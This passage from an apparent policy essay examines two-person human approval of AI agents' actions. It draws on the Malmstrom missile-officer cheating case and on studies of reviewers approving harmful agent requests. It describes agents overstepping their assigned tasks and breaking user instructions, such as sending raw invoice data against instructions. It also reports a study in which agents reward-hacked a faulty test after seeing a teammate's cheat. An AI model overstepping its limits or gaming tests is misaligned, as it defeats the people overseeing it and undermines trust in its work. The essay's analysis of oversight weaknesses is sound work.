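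The two checks may be less independent than the word "separately" suggests. An explanatory passage in the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*) allows both people to work for the same organization, and one can be the system's operator. The system's automatic logs can be enough to record the checks. Neither the article nor the recital expressly prevents the second person from seeing the first person's answer beforehand or limits how an employer may grade the two. The requirement also covers only decisions based on a match, so it would not apply to an agent that deletes a database.

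### How often people approve agents' requests

Formal co-signing seems to be rare in programming, where agents are most common. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examines code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 78.9 percent of them, one developer both reviewed the agent's contribution and worked on it. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

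Most of the available figures therefore describe people deciding alone. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse.

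Tests are more informative when researchers know which requests people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes went beyond its assigned task. The last column of the table gives the result for two such people if their failures were independent.

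| Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | One person approves | Two independent people both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | A planted dangerous command | 86% | 75% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short prompt | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 55% | 30% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, organized evidence | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 24% | 6% |
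| Yan's participants, asked about every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 40% | 16% |

The highest figure comes from a company promoting an automated alternative to human approval, and its testers were not working on their own projects. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers may have been unusually alert, because they saw far more bad requests than a real reviewer would. Some of Yan's participants may have approved extra actions because they liked the additions. But in all three studies, people approved many bad requests even though they had nothing to hide.

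Code reviewers do not seem much more lenient toward agents than toward people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 54.9 percent of agents' changes without revision, compared with 58.5 percent of people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed fell from over half in 2025 to about 12 percent by February 2026, close to the 14 percent for people's changes.

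### Counting two signatures as two checks

On one view, the Malmstrom case is a reason for organizations not to assume that a second signature adds an independent judgment. The officers had a duty to correct and report each other, yet they shared test answers for two years without anyone reporting it. Co-signers of an AI system's actions would likewise work together, see the same information and depend on each other's goodwill.

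Each step of this argument is open to objection. Officers had a duty to report cheating in the classroom, but the two-person rule did not apply there, so the cheating was not strictly a failure of paired checking. The answers also spread through a network of officers, and the clearest case of one crew partner covering for another at Malmstrom involved an open blast door, not a test. The two people who approve an AI system's actions may also not resemble a missile crew, because they could work in different cities and never meet.

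The conclusion holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on Malmstrom. Two people's checks aren't independent if both rely on the same misleading screen, and in the Munich bribery experiment officials often dropped an objection after learning that their partner disagreed. At Malmstrom, the wing's commanders saw good test scores and an excellent inspection result while the cheating went on. If co-signers covered for each other, a company's managers would similarly see two signatures on every action and very few complaints.

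### Judging a machine's errors

Malmstrom may be a poor comparison because the officers were hiding their own errors or those of friends, while a co-signer judges a machine. Refusing an agent's request does not hurt a colleague's career, and the agent cannot shun the person who refuses. Co-signers with no reason to hide an error are more likely to let it through from inattention than from loyalty, so an organization should worry about inattention first.

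Anthropic's tests are good evidence that people can fail to stop dangerous commands even when they gain nothing by letting them through. Its testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If two people each catch 5 percent independently, together they catch less than 10 percent, so collusion could make the checking only slightly worse. Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated checker, which missed 116 of them. The testers caught only six of those.

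Co-signers may also lack the information they need to judge a request. A missile crew could compare an action with a checklist, but an agent's request can look harmless when the problem lies in what it did earlier. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so two people who see only that request would probably both approve it.

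If this is the main problem, a second signature may be a poor remedy. With the short prompt, a decision took a median of 16.3 seconds, so two people would spend a combined 33 seconds or so on each request. One person with the organized evidence also took about 33 seconds, and approved 24 percent of the bad requests, compared with the 30 percent expected from the pair. The groups had only 20 people each, so this difference could be due to chance. Relying on one reviewer also gives no protection if that reviewer wants to do harm, and such protection was half the purpose of the Air Force's two-person rule.

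Another remedy is to ask co-signers for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests whose consequences are hard to undo could require extra confirmation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If co-signers reviewed only those actions, a workload of 300 requests a day would shrink to two or three.

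The weak point in this view is that the error belongs to the machine only until someone approves the action. After that, two people have approved a mistake, and they may have as much reason to hide it as a launch officer had to hide a wrong answer.

Refusing to approve an action can also delay work that other people are waiting for. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. Approvers who seem inattentive may partly be responding to what their employer rewards.

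### Reviewers with a record to protect

The Malmstrom case is most relevant to pairs of approvers whose employer grades them on speed or on a spotless record, because they can gain by covering for each other, as the officers did. This argument has four premises, and there is an objection to each.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The employer grades co-signers on how quickly they work or how few of their approvals prove wrong. | Many people who approve agents' actions use the agents for their own work, and nobody grades their approvals. |
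| Co-signers sometimes discover a wrong approval before the employer does. | Software can log every action, so the employer may find the error first. |
| Reporting the error hurts both partners, while silence costs them nothing unless someone finds out. | Some employers give people credit for reporting their own mistakes promptly. |
| People in this position will sometimes keep quiet. | Malmstrom's officers all faced the same pressure, and the Air Force never implicated about half of them. |

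The objections about grading and credit limit where the argument applies but do not refute it. It would still apply to a bank employee whose bonus depends on an error rate, though not to a programmer approving commands on a personal project.

Logs are a more serious obstacle to hiding an error. But a log of approvals would show only that two people approved an action on Tuesday, not that one of them realized on Thursday that it was a mistake. Someone also has to look at the records, and for two years nobody looked at the texts on officers' phones at Malmstrom.

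Some officers were never implicated, which suggests that some pairs of approvers would hide errors and others would not. If half of all approvers would hide an error, and partners did not influence each other, both partners would hide it in one pair out of four. Errors would stay hidden more often than that if only one partner noticed them, or if one talked the other out of reporting them.

If two approvers are graded on how fast they clear a queue, each may start approving whatever the other has approved, without the two discussing it. They would be colluding even if no bad request ever came up.

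Of the three views, this one makes the best use of the Malmstrom evidence, but it doesn't explain how the trouble starts without the point about inattention. Two tired people can approve a harmful action without meaning to deceive anyone. How their employer grades them then affects whether others hear about it.

### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage invoices and shared files. The agent proposes 300 actions a day, three of them harmful, and two employees, Ines and Paul, must both approve each action. The company ranks its reviewers by the share of their approvals that it never has to reverse. Ines and Paul each approve 55 percent of harmful actions and 91.7 percent of harmless ones, the rates Hossain and colleagues measured with the short prompt. Their first judgments are independent.

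On an average day they disagree about 45 harmless actions and one or two harmful ones. Whoever objects is therefore wrong about 97 percent of the time. They could easily learn to settle disagreements by letting the objector give way, which would be a costly habit:

| What happens when they disagree | Harmful actions approved per day |
|---|---|
| The objection always stands | 0.9 |
| The objector gives way half the time | 1.65 |
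| The objector always gives way | 2.4 |

One reviewer working alone would approve 1.65. Adding a second reviewer therefore gives no extra protection if whoever objects gives way half the time, and gives less protection than a single reviewer if the objector always gives way. This is true even when neither reviewer hides anything.

One Thursday, Ines notices that the agent has given a supplier access to a folder of its competitors' prices. She and Paul both approved this two days earlier. If she reports it, the company will reverse the approval and count it against them both. She tells Paul, because his ranking is at stake too. The supplier doesn't seem to have opened the folder, so they remove its access and don't report the mistake.

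A few weeks later Paul discovers another bad approval. Reporting it could lead someone to review their earlier decisions and find the folder. He tells Ines, and they fix this one quietly too. Each now knows something that could harm the other, and neither can report it without admitting their own part.

The ranking makes pairs who keep quiet about their mistakes look more skilled than pairs who report them. Suppose the objector gives way half the time, so that a pair approves 33 harmful actions in 20 working days. The reviewers later notice three of them, and the company finds 5 percent of those that nobody reports. A pair that reported all three would have between four and five reversals that month, while an equally accurate pair that reported none would have one or two.

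Adding one term to the earlier model of an officer's decision to report shows what might change this. Ines reports an error if

*pF* + *D* > *S* + *R* + *qH*

The new term, *R*, is the harm to her ranking. The invented values are 1 for *pF* (the expected penalty for silence, from a 5 percent chance of losing 20), 5 for duty (*D*), 3 for Paul's resentment (*S*) and 4 for *R*. Once she has hidden an error, a new report has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. If it is exposed, she loses 10, so *qH*, her expected loss from exposure, rises from 0 to 5. Each row below the first changes one company policy.

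| Policy | First error: reasons to report and to stay silent | After hiding one error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 and 7: silent | 6 and 12: silent |
| Grading is pass-fail | 6 and 3: reports | 6 and 8: silent |
| Errors that reviewers report never count against them, even old ones | 6 and 3: reports | 6 and 3: reports |
| Each reviewer records a judgment before seeing the other's | 6 and 7: silent | 6 and 12: silent |
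| An outside office accepts anonymous reports | 6 and 7: silent | 6 and 12: silent |
| Outsiders recheck a fifth of all approvals | 10 and 7: reports | 10 and 11: silent |

Pass-fail grading removes the loss in ranking, at least for reviewers who are comfortably above the pass mark. But it doesn't get a pair who already share a secret to report it, because they still fear what a report would reveal. Rechecking doesn't either, although it raises the chance of discovery from 5 to about 25 percent and makes a report slightly less likely to expose anything new. With these numbers, only a promise that covers old errors gets the pair to reveal the earlier secret.

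Separate judgments could reduce the number of harmful actions that get approved, but they do not make reporting more likely. Anonymity would not protect the person who reported the folder, because Paul would know who it was. The office would be more useful to a third employee who noticed the supplier's access.

Other pairs might copy the quiet repairs if they saw Ines and Paul rise in the ranking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found something similar among AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. This is a parallel and not evidence about people, because the agents had no careers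 or friendships at stake and the record gave them working code as well as a sign of approval. The models also differed, and one, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

### Lessons for employers

The Malmstrom case most strongly supports changing how employers grade the people who approve an AI system's actions. An employer can use a pass-fail test to check whether they are good enough to do the job without making them compete over small differences in score. The Air Force switched to pass-fail grading for its launch officers in 2014, though the effect is unclear.

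Reviewers should be graded on something they cannot improve by staying silent. An employer could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and see whether each reviewer refuses it. The launch officers' experience suggests keeping the stakes low and varying the requests. If bonuses depended on spotting the imitations and every reviewer received the same ones, someone would soon tell the others what to look for.

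Employers should also treat reported errors as information. Launch officers had learned to keep their mistakes to themselves. A company could leave self-reported errors out of reviewers' grades and use them to find confusing requests. It could still punish someone who knowingly approved a harmful action, in line with Reason's idea of a just culture. A company that introduces such a policy late should let people disclose old errors on the same terms. Malmstrom's officers had no such promise in January 2014, and only 17 came forward.

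Each co-signer should record a judgment before seeing the partner's. Brian Weeden read his deputies' test papers before the wing did, so the wing never saw the mistakes he helped them correct. If the software stores both first answers, a manager can see how often the two agreed before talking, even if one later changes their answer. They should still be able to talk, because most of their disagreements may concern harmless actions. Recording the first answers separately would also give practical meaning to the "separate" verification in the AI Act, since a log entry proves little about independence if the second person could see the first one's answer.

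Rotating partners or pairing them at random would make favors harder to return, but at Malmstrom the answers spread far beyond crew partners.

A reporting route outside the team is necessary because a manager may also benefit from a clean record, as Malmstrom's squadron commanders did from high test scores. But Malmstrom's officers could already report to the inspector general, and none of those implicated seems to have done so to stop the cheating. The maintenance worker who reported the sleeping deputy and the sailor who spoke up at Charleston had less to lose. An employer could therefore make the route known to people who deal with the results of an agent's actions, such as the staff who manage access to shared folders. They can notice a bad approval and did not sign it themselves.
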